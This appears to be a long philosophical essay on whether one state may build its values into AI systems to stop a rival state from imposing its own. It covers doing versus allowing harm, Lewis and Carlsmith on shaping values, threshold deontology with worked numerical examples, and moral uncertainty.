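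A mutual halt would require B's agreement. The usual objection is that each state would do better by carrying on while the other stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a model in which two states, one ahead and one behind, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would ruin both. The model also accounts for the size of the lead, the advantage of winning over losing, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain it is that anybody can build superintelligence.

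In a simplified example with invented numbers, a safe win is worth 1 to a state and losing is worth 0. If both states pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, but has an 80% chance of winning if there is none. Racing is therefore worth 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, minus 0.15 times the harm of a catastrophe. Pausing is better if that harm is above 1.2. Now suppose that losing is worth 0.5, because the loser still shares in the benefits. Pausing is then worth 0.75 and racing is worth 0.765 minus the same amount for catastrophe, so pausing is better if the harm is above 0.1.

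Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less over the loser. They describe four situations. Both states pause if both fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. In between, both may prefer to pause together but each worries that the other will cheat, so the result depends on trust. The leader may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it. This last situation resembles the two-state case, except that the leader stops because it fears a catastrophe.

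In the model, B need not share A's humility to agree to a halt, but it must believe either that superintelligence could escape its control or that losing to A would be bearable. A could make losing more bearable by promising that people in B will be free to refuse A's values, whoever builds the technology first. Protecting people's freedom to choose might therefore also make a halt easier to negotiate. The model is less helpful on whether B would keep its word. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that even an agreement that serves both states' interests could fail for practical reasons, such as the lack of any way to verify it.

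Rendall and colleagues think the key difficulties with a ban include verifying it and getting states to accept the monitoring this requires. In the long run, they expect better algorithms to let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, which would make a ban harder to enforce. They also discuss putting the technology under an international agency, or concentrating advanced research in an international monopoly like the one American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Such plans face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy. After a halt, somebody would still eventually have to decide what values the systems should have, but the halt would give people time to arrange that decision better.

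They are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if these other efforts fail. It would make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to keep it under control. That is a good reason to do it, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent B from imposing its values, because research that makes an AI system follow its developers' intentions more reliably will also help B's developers. To protect people from B as well as from a loss of control, A will have to combine joint research with something else.

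A's remaining option is to make sure that people can refuse B's values. It could fund several competing models, require schools to be able to switch between them, and pay for independent tests with public results. The alternatives would have to be good enough that choosing one did not mean worse teaching or medical care. A could offer its own model among them, since people could turn it down. This would probably be expensive, and A would have no authority over schools in other countries, though it could help those that asked.

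B might object that freedom to choose is itself one of A's values. This objection has some force, particularly where a community thinks that its elders should decide what children learn. But A can leave that community free to adopt B's tutor or none, whereas if B imposes its own tutor, nobody is free to adopt A's. Cases in which the elders and the children disagree are harder.

If people with real alternatives still preferred B's models, B's values might spread almost as widely as before. A would not have failed in its duty, because it had to prevent the imposition of those values, and nobody would be imposing them. A would also have met its duty if it made a serious effort to block B or negotiate a halt and B prevailed anyway, since a duty of conduct doesn't require success, but it would have no such defence if it never tried. If A could stop B only by imposing its own values, the duty to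 prevent would not by itself permit A to do so.

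## What is wrong with imposing values, and whether "someone will do it anyway" excuses it

If State A may not impose its own values even to stop State B from imposing its values, then imposing values must wrong people in something like the way that injuring them does. But philosophers developed the doctrine of doing and allowing around cases such as drownings, poisonings and runaway trolleys, and a foreign government can instil its idea of duty in a country's children without killing anyone. Somebody could accept everything Foot and Woollard say about physical harm and still doubt that it applies to State A.

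People might object to living under B's values because the values made them worse off, because somebody ruled them without their consent, or because somebody else formed their values or their children's. In the case of the landlord whose leases require every garden in town to be lawn, a tenant might find her lawn cheaper to keep than vegetables were and still resent the lease. Perhaps the most troubling result is that her son, who has never seen a vegetable garden, might want only lawn and resent nothing.

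Here a machine does much of the imposing. According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kamm argues that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can. Reasons for the doctrine based on what we owe to victims therefore still apply, though reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not. Woollard thinks how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on conventions that nobody has established yet. This matters less in the two-state case because B chooses the values on purpose.

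### Being made worse off

An AI tutor that discourages girls from studying engineering may deprive them of income and interesting work. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a subtler loss, called value collapse. AI assistants could misread what we value, or quietly manipulate us, until we drift from the many things we used to care about towards a few goals that are easy to optimise. Someone who asks an assistant to help her be a better friend might end up answering every message within an hour but hardly ever seeing her friends.

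We have no general right not to be made worse off. A baker loses income when a rival sells better bread, but the rival violates no right of his. People who are made worse off can appeal to a negative right only when the loss comes through something like deception, coercion or hiding a medical risk. In those cases the distinction between doing and allowing works much as it does for injuries. Kamm thinks we have a stronger claim to what we have independently of an agent's current efforts than to what we have only with that agent's help. A girl's curiosity about bridges does not depend on B's efforts, so B takes something from her if its tutor talks her out of it. If A fails to protect her, she loses only what she would have kept with A's help.

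Anyone now alive can make this complaint if B's values leave them worse off, whether they live in A, in B or elsewhere. Some people will be better off, and any complaint they have must be about something else.

Future people are in a stranger position. In a January 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls Derek Parfit's point that when we influence future generations, we nearly always influence which people will exist. Values affect who marries whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people would be born if B won than if A won. A woman born in 2150 under B's values, with a life worth living, can't say she would have been better off if A had acted, because then she would never have been born.

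The doctrine could also be made to cover too much. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything we do may have harmful effects in the distant future that nobody can foresee. If doing harm is so hard to justify, we should apparently do as little as possible. Unruh's reply depends on whether our conduct raises anybody's risk of harm, judged in advance. Writing loyalty to the government into every tutor probably raises that risk, while a trip to the shops probably doesn't. A therefore can't defend its abstention by saying that any action might hurt somebody in the distant future.

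### Being ruled without consent

People can object to being ruled even if they have lost nothing. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports the worry that when a small group of actors chooses the values of a sufficiently powerful AI, the choice will significantly affect people who don't share those values. Some politicians want this. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, quotes the former US senator Kyrsten Sinema, who wanted to make sure that "American values are the values of the world." Even someone who greatly admires American values could object that people in other countries had no vote on this.

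The right behind this complaint is negative, since everyone could respect it by leaving us alone. But people in different countries hold it against different governments. A's citizens can vote out a government that puts its values into their tutors, so they have a weaker complaint against A than against B, although elections may be little comfort to a permanent minority. If B's citizens can't remove their government, they have a strong complaint against it, and they would have the same complaint against A if A's values reached them instead. People in third countries can complain about whichever state prevails, unless their own elected government freely bought the system and can replace it. Future people can't vote now, but every generation inherits laws it didn't make. They have a serious complaint if we make our laws very hard to repeal.

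The distinction between doing and allowing fits this complaint better than it fits a broken leg. A broken leg hurts just as much if nobody broke it, so critics such as Bennett can ask why it matters how an agent was involved. But people can be ruled only if someone rules them. If B governs a clinic's patients through its medical system, B rules them and A doesn't, however easily A could have prevented it. The patients may say that A abandoned them, but then they are claiming a positive right to A's help. Carlsmith makes the related point that domination and oppression need agents on both ends, so in this respect we have less to fear from chance than from other people.

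### Lewis and the Conditioners

The classic statement of the objection to shaping other people's values is in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), by the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis. He argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including earlier generations over later ones and, without a world state, one nation over the rest. Lewis imagined a generation that had learned, through eugenics and scientific education, to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Everyone born afterwards would be weaker, even if they inherited wonderful machines, because that generation would have already decided how they would use them. He called the few people in charge the Conditioners.

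Parents and teachers have always tried to form the young, but Lewis thought the Conditioners would have vastly more power to do so. Earlier theorists could be ignored, and Lewis was grateful that real mothers, nurses and children had ignored those like John Locke, who wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry. The Conditioners would also stand outside the morality they taught. A Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and seemly to die for his country believed it, and thought the same moral law bound them both. A Conditioner would teach it because brave soldiers are useful. Lewis compared the father to an old bird teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioner to a poultry-keeper. He concluded that ruling is tyranny and obeying is slavery unless rulers and ruled both answer to an objective morality.

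A humble state will welcome this view. If A's ministers doubt that any values are objectively right, writing their own into every tutor would make them poultry-keepers by Lewis's standards. But if B's leaders sincerely believe in their values and consider themselves bound by them, B looks more like the old bird, and only a doubting A would be a tyrant. That result is awkward, because B's sincerity is unlikely to reassure parents who reject its values.

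### Where Carlsmith draws the line

Carlsmith thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. If there is no objective morality, Lewis's argument makes ordinary parents tyrants along with the Conditioners, because a young child has no settled values for a parent to consult. A mother who teaches her son to share can't first check whether he is selfish at heart, since there may be no answer yet. Carlsmith describes children as partly clay, and thinks adults remain so.

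Carlsmith also distinguishes creating someone with certain values from changing the values of someone who already exists. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. This differs from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps. Knowing what Bob would choose doesn't make him a slave either, because he still makes his own choices without coercion, and your freedom in creating him doesn't reduce his. But creating people can still be tyrannical, as in Carlsmith's example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime.

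For people who already exist, he asks whether they actively consent to an influence on their values, understand what they are getting into, and are free not to take part. He would welcome thought experiments from somebody trying to change his moral views, but not direct adjustments to his neurons, and he thinks this would hold even if some values were objectively true. He allows exceptions for defence, so if a Nazi is about to kill five children, you may shoot the Nazi with a dart that makes him permanently kind. But you may not use the dart on a neighbour who peacefully stacks boxes of paperclips in her garden, because her values are merely different from yours and don't lead her to violate anybody's basic boundaries.

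Adults have a negative right against others changing their values by going around their judgement. This right is similar to the right against bodily interference, and Quinn's idea that something is ours only if we have a say over it supports both, if our minds belong to us as our bodies do. An AI tutor plainly threatens the right if it tries thousands of phrasings on a child until it finds the ones that make her loyal, but hardly does if it argues openly for a view and the pupil can switch it off. Children can't have a right not to be shaped at all, but they may have a right not to be shaped so thoroughly that they can never reconsider their values. These rights don't depend on nationality, so B's citizens hold them against B as much as A's citizens do.

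Future people will have these rights too, once they exist. Somebody who buries a bomb can injure a child born ten years later, and a state that builds systems to prevent anyone from questioning its values can wrong people born long after its leaders have died. These people's complaint doesn't depend on whether they would otherwise have had better lives, so Parfit's point doesn't defeat it, though it does defeat the complaint that they were made worse off.

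Carlsmith's remarks on stepping back are less favorable to A. He says that if we decline to influence the future's values, some mixture of chance, natural selection, unintended consequences and "other agents" will determine them. He agrees that stepping back can be wise and is a good way to avoid becoming a tyrant, but he denies that it is the privileged choice in principle. Other people are agents like us, and their influence isn't automatically more legitimate than ours. In the two-state case, if A steps back, it leaves the shaping of values mainly to B, so A can't say that it left anybody's values unformed.

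He wants our civilisation to become much wiser before anyone makes irrevocable choices about the long-term future, and to make those choices through a fair, inclusive and politically legitimate process. A government that rushes its values into every classroom because a rival is about to do the same would fail that standard. So he isn't recommending that A hurry to build in its own values.

### Whether thin values impose less

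Suppose A builds in only protections for people's freedom to choose and revise their own values. The strongest argument that this imposes less is that it leaves people with remedies. A devout family can use a devout tutor, and a daughter who loses her faith at nineteen can find another. If A has made a mistake, people can notice it and change course. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives some support to the importance of revision. It uses equations and simulations to model how social norms might develop in populations that use AI frequently, and reports a prominent risk of value lock-in when the AI's values don't adapt. A state could therefore freeze a society's norms by building today's sensible opinions into AI and never updating them.

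Thin values also resemble the boundaries in Carlsmith's dart example. They stop people from taking over one another's minds without requiring everyone to want the same things.

The best argument on the other side is that giving people a choice changes the options they choose between. In a village where everybody keeps the Sabbath, a child grows up with a day when no shop is open and all her friends are at home. If her tutor presents the Sabbath as one of five ways to spend a Saturday, she may still be free to keep it, but she can no longer experience it as her grandmother did. Somebody must also decide at what age she may overrule her parents and what counts as manipulating her rather than persuading her, and people who disagree about how to live will disagree about these questions too.

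Thin values also need protection. Drexel points out that American engineers deliberately built the internet on libertarian principles, with open protocols and no central control. That was already a choice of values, and it didn't last everywhere. China built its Great Firewall on the same technology and now exports its censorship and surveillance tools. Companies might likewise use A's carefully neutral tutor to maximise the time children spend looking at the screen.

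Thin values probably impose less, because most people who dislike them can go on living by other values. But they impose something different on the village, and A should admit that the village loses something it had reason to want. A will also have to defend thin values actively, so adopting them isn't really a way of staying out of the matter.

### The second assassin

Many politicians would object that if somebody will impose values anyway, A does nothing wrong by imposing its own first. Sinema's hope for American values followed a warning that China would program AI with Chinese ones.

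Howard-Snyder's best-known example tests this kind of excuse. An assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor, and a second assassin, Baxter, will shoot Victor if Sassan doesn't. Sassan knows this, and he shoots Victor dead. Victor would also have died if Sassan had gone home or sat down, so Bennett's test, which counts what an agent could have done, apparently implies that Sassan merely allowed the death. But Sassan shot him, and it is hard to imagine a clearer case of killing.

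Bennett replied that we should ask why Victor died at that precise moment, since without Sassan he would have died slightly later. Howard-Snyder blocks this reply by giving Baxter a faster gun or a closer position, so that even if Sassan lets his last chance pass, Baxter can still kill Victor at exactly the same time. Saying that Sassan is responsible for Victor's dying from this particular bullet doesn't help, because Baxter could have a switch that makes Sassan's own gun fire. And we can't say that Sassan is responsible for Victor's being killed by Sassan, because the test was supposed to determine whether Sassan killed him.

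Howard-Snyder gives a similar counterexample to tests based on what would have happened without the agent. Franz, an SS officer, tortures somebody to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz is still the torturer, and she says that Hans's presence in no way diminishes the wrong.

Foot's account gives the right answer in both cases because it depends on who started the sequence that actually led to the death. By the same reasoning, if A writes its values into the world's tutors, A imposes them rather than merely allowing them to be imposed, even if B's engineers had planned to release theirs the same afternoon.

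Sassan also knew he could turn his gun on Baxter, so Victor's death was certain only if Sassan declined to prevent it. A can likewise stop B, so it can't treat B's victory as a fixed fact. If A could stop B by protecting people's freedom to choose, then its claim that somebody will impose values in any event is false.

### Glover's weapons scientist

A consequentialist may be unmoved, since on that view it doesn't matter who acts if the results are the same. In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover 2003), Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way, and that the excuse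 would apply equally to a hired killer or an overseer at a gas chamber.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, summarises Glover's conclusion that an act that makes no difference isn't wrong, but that acts often make a difference even when they seem not to. The scientist could have done useful research instead. His refusal might make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job, he will look like a hypocrite when he campaigns against such work. Some effects also feed on themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people stop buying a currency, for example, confidence falls and even fewer people buy it.

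Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have a good case for taking the job. But Glover contrasts ordinary people with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could matter enormously, and a leading AI power is much more like Russell. If A imposes its values, smaller states will find it easier to do the same, and each new example will make restraint look more foolish. A will also lose its standing to object if B imposes its own values.

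A might say instead that its contribution is too small to matter, since dozens of governments and companies influence what AI systems value. Glover answers this with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel some scruples, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but everyone goes hungry again. Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's share as a hundredth of the harm to each villager, not as zero. The same reasoning applies to a hundred developers who each tilt a few answers.

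Some people respond by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover distrusts this test when it ignores what others will actually do. A state in a balance of terror might disarm because the world would be safer if every state did, and then be annihilated because no other state followed. A humble state could make a similar mistake. The world might be better if no government shaped AI values, but A knows that B will shape them.

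Glover is just as critical of a principle he takes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, roughly that the lie may come into the world, and may even dominate it, but not through me. This closely resembles A's reason for abstaining. Glover objects that the principle assumes a moral difference between acts and omissions, and that other people usually suffer so that we can keep our hands clean. He recalls a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover adds that we can admire people who live by Solzhenitsyn's principle without thinking that they always act rightly. A's ministers might deserve that sort of admiration.

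### The same people or different people

The fact that a rival would have acted anyway can still matter morally, depending on who would have suffered. Suppose, unlike in the original case, that B's values are clearly worse than A's. B is about to give ten million children abroad a tutor that teaches obedience and punishes doubt. A could first give them a tutor that teaches reverence for A's constitution but lets pupils switch to a different tutor at sixteen. If the same ten million children would otherwise have had B's tutor, A's tutor may leave none of them worse off. They could then still complain that A ruled them without consent and formed their values, but not that A made their lives worse.

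Does this make A's imposition permissible? A puzzle of Kamm's seems to suggest that it does. It seems you may turn a trolley away from five people and onto me, killing me as a side effect. You must not hurl me at the trolley to stop it, even though this would only paralyse me, because you would be using me as a means. But if you could do either, it seems you may hurl me and must not turn the trolley, so the availability of the more harmful option somehow makes the less harmful one permissible.

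This doesn't fully carry over to A. Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, points out that the worse option has this effect only if it was itself permissible. If a murderer is deciding whether to freeze or burn me, and I beg him to freeze me, he must freeze me rather than burn me, but he still may not kill me. B's plan is also wrong, so being gentler doesn't make A's plan right. These cases also involve one agent choosing between its own options, whereas here the worse plan is B's. A closer comparison is pushing a woman out of the path of a speeding car and breaking her wrist. We think this is permissible because she escapes something much worse, she would almost certainly agree to it, and there was no gentler way to save her. A has to meet the last two conditions as well.

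Pummer thinks an unusual form of agreement by the victim is what matters in Kamm's puzzle. I can tell you not to enter my house, but add that if you do, you should take off your shoes. I haven't invited you in, but I have given up any complaint about your entering in socks rather than boots. Similarly, parents abroad could tell A to leave their children alone, but add that they would rather have A's tutor than B's. Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that nobody needs to say anything so odd. At most, the victim must not prefer the greater harm, and even that preference wouldn't always make the greater harm permissible. If hurling me would only break my arm, you still couldn't kill me with the trolley just because I preferred it.

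Pummer's stricter condition seems better for governments. They usually have time to ask, and ranking two sets of values is much harder than ranking paralysis and death. A government that followed Graham might too easily decide that anybody who preferred B's values was like the man who would rather die than break his arm.

Some philosophers reject Kamm's principle altogether. *Against substitutive harm* denies that the victims are no worse off than they would otherwise permissibly have been. A leaves the children no worse off than B would have, but B's treatment of them would not have been permissible either. Everyone owed it to the children to let them keep their freedom to reconsider, and under either tutor they are worse off than if they had kept it.

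Kamm's account of letting die supports the same conclusion. She thinks letting die is often easier to justify than killing because the victim loses only what he would have had with the agent's help, and because saving him would interfere with the agent. A killing that shares both features is morally equivalent to letting die. With B standing ready, the children lose only a freedom they could have kept with A's help, so A's imposition seems to have the first feature. It lacks the second, since no one has to interfere with A for A to refrain from imposing its values. A's conduct may therefore be easier to justify than imposing values on children who would otherwise have been free, but it isn't morally equivalent to allowing.

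None of this excuses what A does to people whom B would have spared. Graham describes a trolley that you can either turn onto one bystander, killing him, or stop by hurling a different bystander at it, paralysing her. He says you may hurl her if enough lives are at stake to justify it even if you couldn't turn the trolley. The threat to the man on the side track doesn't weaken her claim not to be hurled, because she was never going to be on that track.

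Most real policies would affect both groups. Suppose B's tutor would reach 40 million children and A's would reach 50 million, of whom 38 million would otherwise have had B's. A can tell those 38 million that it spared them something worse. It can't say that to the other 12 million, who would have kept learning from their own teachers, perhaps because their villages were too remote for B to bother with. Nor can A answer them by pointing to the two million who now escape both tutors. To justify what it does to the 12 million, A needs a reason that would hold even if B had endangered no one.

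The excuse also weakens with time. Different people will be born depending on whether A or B wins, so eventually hardly anyone living under A's values would otherwise have lived under B's. A can't tell those later generations that it saved them from B, and they can't say that B would have spared them, but they can still ask why A made its values so hard for them to change.

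## How much the difference weighs when the stakes are very large

Most of the argument so far has not depended on B's values being worse than A's. Suppose B's values are far worse, and billions of people will live under them for generations. Someone who agrees that A would only be allowing this may still think A has to stop it.

Stakes this large could end A's permission to stand by, and they could also lift the prohibition on A imposing its own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* points out that philosophers have mostly discussed when a disaster permits us to break a moral rule. It is equally plausible that we lose our freedom to put our own concerns first when the consequences are bad enough. A could lose that freedom quite early as the stakes rise. A rich state may have to pay for inspectors or accept a trade war long before it is permitted to write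 its own creed into foreign schoolbooks.

### Absolute limits, thresholds and weights

A constraint is a moral rule that forbids some kinds of action even when they would produce better results, and an absolute constraint has no exceptions. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". A Kantian government in A's position would never impose its values, however bad B's were, but it could still block B or bargain with it.

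The usual objection to absolutism is a case in which a hidden nuclear device will kill a million people unless somebody tortures an innocent person. Many people think this case refutes any morality that forbids torture even then. A could face a less gruesome version. Suppose B's systems would keep a billion people in lifelong fear, and A could prevent this only by making foreign schools teach A's civics lessons for a year. An absolutist would have to refuse. Elizabeth Anscombe thought a truly moral person would not even consider breaking the rule, while Bernard Williams thought such situations lie beyond morality, so we simply act. Neither view helps a cabinet much, because a cabinet has to consider its options and give reasons for its choice.

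Many philosophers who want to keep constraints therefore give them a threshold, so that a constraint holds only until the consequences of obeying it become bad enough. We might be forbidden to torture one person to save two others but permitted to do it to save a thousand. Some philosophers set the same threshold for every constraint. Others use a sliding scale, with higher thresholds for worse wrongs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, stepping on a snail has a lower threshold than stepping on a baby.

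Multiplying the weight of harms done by a fixed factor gives a simple sliding scale. If doing harm weighs five times as much as allowing it, A may do a harm only to prevent one that is more than five times as large. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes thresholds this way: killing one person to save billions is permissible because the ratio of benefit to harm is large enough. Sunstein and Vermeule remark that many people's threshold is probably near eighteen lives saved for one taken, which would imply that killing weighs about eighteen times as much as letting die.

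Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, go further and propose mathematical functions for deciding when an act or a legal rule may override a constraint. They think these functions can make economic analysis of the law more ethical without making it less rigorous. Their chapter *Private and public morality* rejects the idea that lawmakers should consider only consequences even if private persons should not. If that is right, A's government has to give doing harm some extra weight, though perhaps less than a private person has to.

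The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary, since it is unclear why the line should be at a thousand lives and not nine hundred. Michael Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, summarizes Alexander's worry as being that thresholds are "alien additions" a theory makes in desperation to escape fatal counterexamples. Alexander also found that thresholds have strange results just below the line. If we are one life short, it seems we may pull another person into danger so that enough people are at risk to justify killing an innocent person to save them all. A government one town short of its threshold could likewise switch off the filter that protects the town from B's models, then claim that the stakes justify imposing its values on everybody. A defender of thresholds could refuse to count dangers that the agent created in order to cross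 the line, but would have to explain why those dangers don't count.

The complaint about precision is easier to answer. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and come across a stranger who needs help. A heart attack justifies breaking the promise and a cut finger doesn't, though nobody can say exactly how serious the stranger's condition has to be. If every inexact limit were arbitrary, hardly any obligation could have exceptions. Weights are inexact too, since nobody can show that doing harm weighs five times as much as allowing it rather than four.

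Explaining why a real constraint should give way at all is harder, but Quinn's argument suggests an answer. He thought a person's body is his own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others. It doesn't follow that his say must override every need, however great. So the constraint can have a threshold and still serve the purpose Quinn gave it, provided the threshold is high enough that people keep a real say over their bodies and minds in ordinary times.

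Critics also suspect that a sliding threshold is really a form of consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may always give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own acts. Whether the critics are right makes no difference to what A should do now. But if the constraint is real and A overrides it to avert a catastrophe, A may still owe an apology or compensation to the people it imposed its values on.

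### A worked example

Suppose A can stop B from imposing B's values only by imposing its own. Imposing A's values would cause 20 units of harm, and imposing B's would cause 60. If A abstains, there is a 0.9 chance that B imposes its values and a 0.1 chance that nobody does. These numbers only illustrate the structure of the decision, because nobody has a unit for measuring such harms.

If A abstains, it allows an expected harm of 0.9 × 60, or 54, where 0.9 is B's chance of prevailing. If A shapes AI values, it does a harm of 20, which we multiply by a weight, *w*, because A does this harm rather than allowing it. A may shape AI values only if 20*w* is below 54, so the break-even weight is 2.7. A may therefore go ahead if doing harm is twice as bad as allowing it, but not if it is five times as bad. If B's chance of prevailing is only 0.5, the expected harm from abstaining falls to 30 and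 the break-even weight to 1.5.

In the original two-state case, B is certain to prevail and neither set of values is worse. The break-even weight is then 1, so A should abstain if doing harm weighs even slightly more than allowing it.

A fixed threshold doesn't depend on how much harm A's own values would do. Suppose A may impose its values whenever this averts more than 50 units of expected harm. The 54 units are then enough whether A's values would do 20 units of harm or 50. With a weight of 2.5, A could impose its values in the first case, where the weighted harm would be 50, but not in the second, where it would be 125. The weight seems better here, because A should need a stronger justification the more harm it does.

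The calculation also assumes that actively helping people gets no extra weight over allowing them to be helped. This matters because if A shapes AI values, it harms some people but also actively rescues others from B. Shelly Kagan made the same observation about Foot's driver, who runs over one person but saves five by driving on. If actively helping people outweighed allowing them to be helped by as much as doing harm outweighs allowing it, we would have to multiply the 54 by *w* as well. The weight would then cancel out, and A could shape AI values whenever its own values were less harmful than B's. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) follows Kagan in adding a second principle, that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to benefit people. It also gives an example against putting extra weight on benefits we provide ourselves, in which a doctor has a vial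 of medicine that can save either one of her patients or five people whom only another doctor can reach. She should let the other doctor have it.

We should also check whether A has only two options. Suppose it could pay for rival models and help schools switch between them, which would reduce B's chance of prevailing to 0.2 and do 2 units of harm to people who dislike having the choice. The weighted total would be 2*w* + 12, which is lower than the total for imposing A's values at any weight of 1 or more, and lower than the total for abstaining at any weight below 21. A government with this option therefore needs only a rough idea of how much worse doing harm is than allowing it.

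### Doubts about the doctrine itself

A's ministers may not know whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, since Quinn and Bennett give good arguments on opposite sides. One way to handle this doubt is to average the weights, as we average uncertain outcomes. If A has a credence of 0.6 that doing harm weighs 5 times as much as allowing it and 0.4 that it weighs the same, the expected weight is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. This is above 2.7, so A abstains. If that first credence is only 0.3, the expected weight is 2.2 and A shapes. The verdict changes at a credence of 0.425.

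This averaging assumes that we can compare amounts of wrongness between moral theories. It takes Quinn and Bennett to agree about how bad it is to allow a unit of harm, and to disagree only about how much worse it is to do that harm. But we could equally assume that they agree about how bad it is to do harm, and that Quinn gives a discount for allowing it. Allowing then counts for a fifth as much as doing on Quinn's view and the same as doing on Bennett's. With a credence of 0.6 in Quinn's view, the expected weight of allowing is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.52. Abstaining now scores 0.52 × 54, or about 28, against 20 for shaping, so A shapes. The verdict is reversed even though A's beliefs about the harms and its confidence in each theory haven't changed.

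Neither theory seems to settle which comparison is correct. Someone who gives up the distinction between killing and letting die could conclude either that letting die is as bad as we thought killing was, or that killing is no worse than we thought letting die was.

MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have defended averaging of this kind for theories that we can compare. Edward Gracely argued in the 1990s that we can't compare the judgements of different ethical theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman also reject such comparisons, and think we should follow the theory we find most credible. In the first version of the calculation, their rule gives the same results as averaging at credences of 0.6 and 0.3. But if A's credence in the higher weight were 0.45, it would abstain if it averaged and shape the AI's values if it followed the more credible theory. Elizabeth Harman and Brian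 Weatherson make the more basic objection that uncertainty about morality doesn't change what we ought to do in this way, just as sincerely believing a false moral theory doesn't make it right to act on it.

Absolute constraints make averaging even harder to accept, since they amount to an infinite weight. If A thought there was one chance in a thousand that Kant was right, the expected weight would still be infinite, and A could never impose its values, even to avert a catastrophe. It would be odd for A's decision to depend entirely on a theory it almost entirely rejects. A can still use averaging to see how much its decision depends on its confidence in the doctrine, but not to make the decision.

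### How bad the rival's values would be

The harm estimates can matter more than the weight. The break-even weight falls to about 1.1 if B's values would cause 25 units of harm instead of 60, and rises to 27 if they would cause 600. In the second case, A could impose its values even if doing harm weighed twenty times as much as allowing it.

Writers on competition between the United States and China differ on this by at least as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest single risk the technology poses. Others fear that an authoritarian state would use AI to abolish free elections and control its population permanently. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction and similar risks of a race may be substantially worse than an adversary gaining decisive power. They also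 mention MacAskill's worry that reckless development could lock in values and leave the world permanently worse than it might have been, even without a catastrophe. If A had to rush to shape AI values before B did, these risks would belong in the estimate of A's own harm, and 20 might be much too low.

Even people who agree on the facts could disagree about the number. Suppose B is governed by the Chinese Communist Party. Somebody who cares only about welfare might expect ordinary life to be fairly comfortable, since rulers whom nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from dissent, and very capable AI might spare a planned economy from blunders like the Great Leap Forward. But authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure. The greatest loss might be the moral progress that a more open society would have made, which is almost impossible to estimate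 because nobody knows what it would have been. Anybody who also values democracy or cultural diversity for its own sake will judge the harm to be much greater than somebody who values only welfare would. A writer in Beijing could assess a future led by the United States in a similar way.

This is awkward for a state that abstains out of humility, because it has to use its own values to judge both harms. If A isn't sure that its values are right, it can't be sure that B's are three times as harmful. Suppose A has a credence of 0.8 in its estimates and 0.2 that it has them the wrong way round. The expected harm of its own values is then 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60, or 28, and that of B's is 52. The break-even weight falls from 2.7 to about 1.7. If A thinks it is as likely to be wrong as right, both harms are 40 and the break-even weight is 0.9, so A should abstain even if doing harm is no worse than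 allowing it. (These averages also compare harms across moral outlooks, so Gracely's objection applies to them too.)

A's humility might instead be about its standing to choose for other people. A then has no reason to think it has ranked the two sets of values wrongly, but it presumably thinks that imposing any values is a serious wrong in itself, and it should count that wrong in both estimates. If it adds 20 units to each, its own values do 40 and B's do 80, and the break-even weight is 1.8. Both kinds of humility therefore make shaping harder to justify in this example.

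However, the belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it is also a moral belief, so a government that is humble about its other values should be no more certain of this one. Doubting it lowers the weight on doing, which makes shaping easier to justify. Suppose again that A's credence in the higher weight is 0.3, so that the expected weight is 2.2. With its original estimates, the break-even weight is 2.7, so A would shape. With the estimates it revised because it might have ranked the values wrongly, the break-even weight is only 1.7, so A would abstain.

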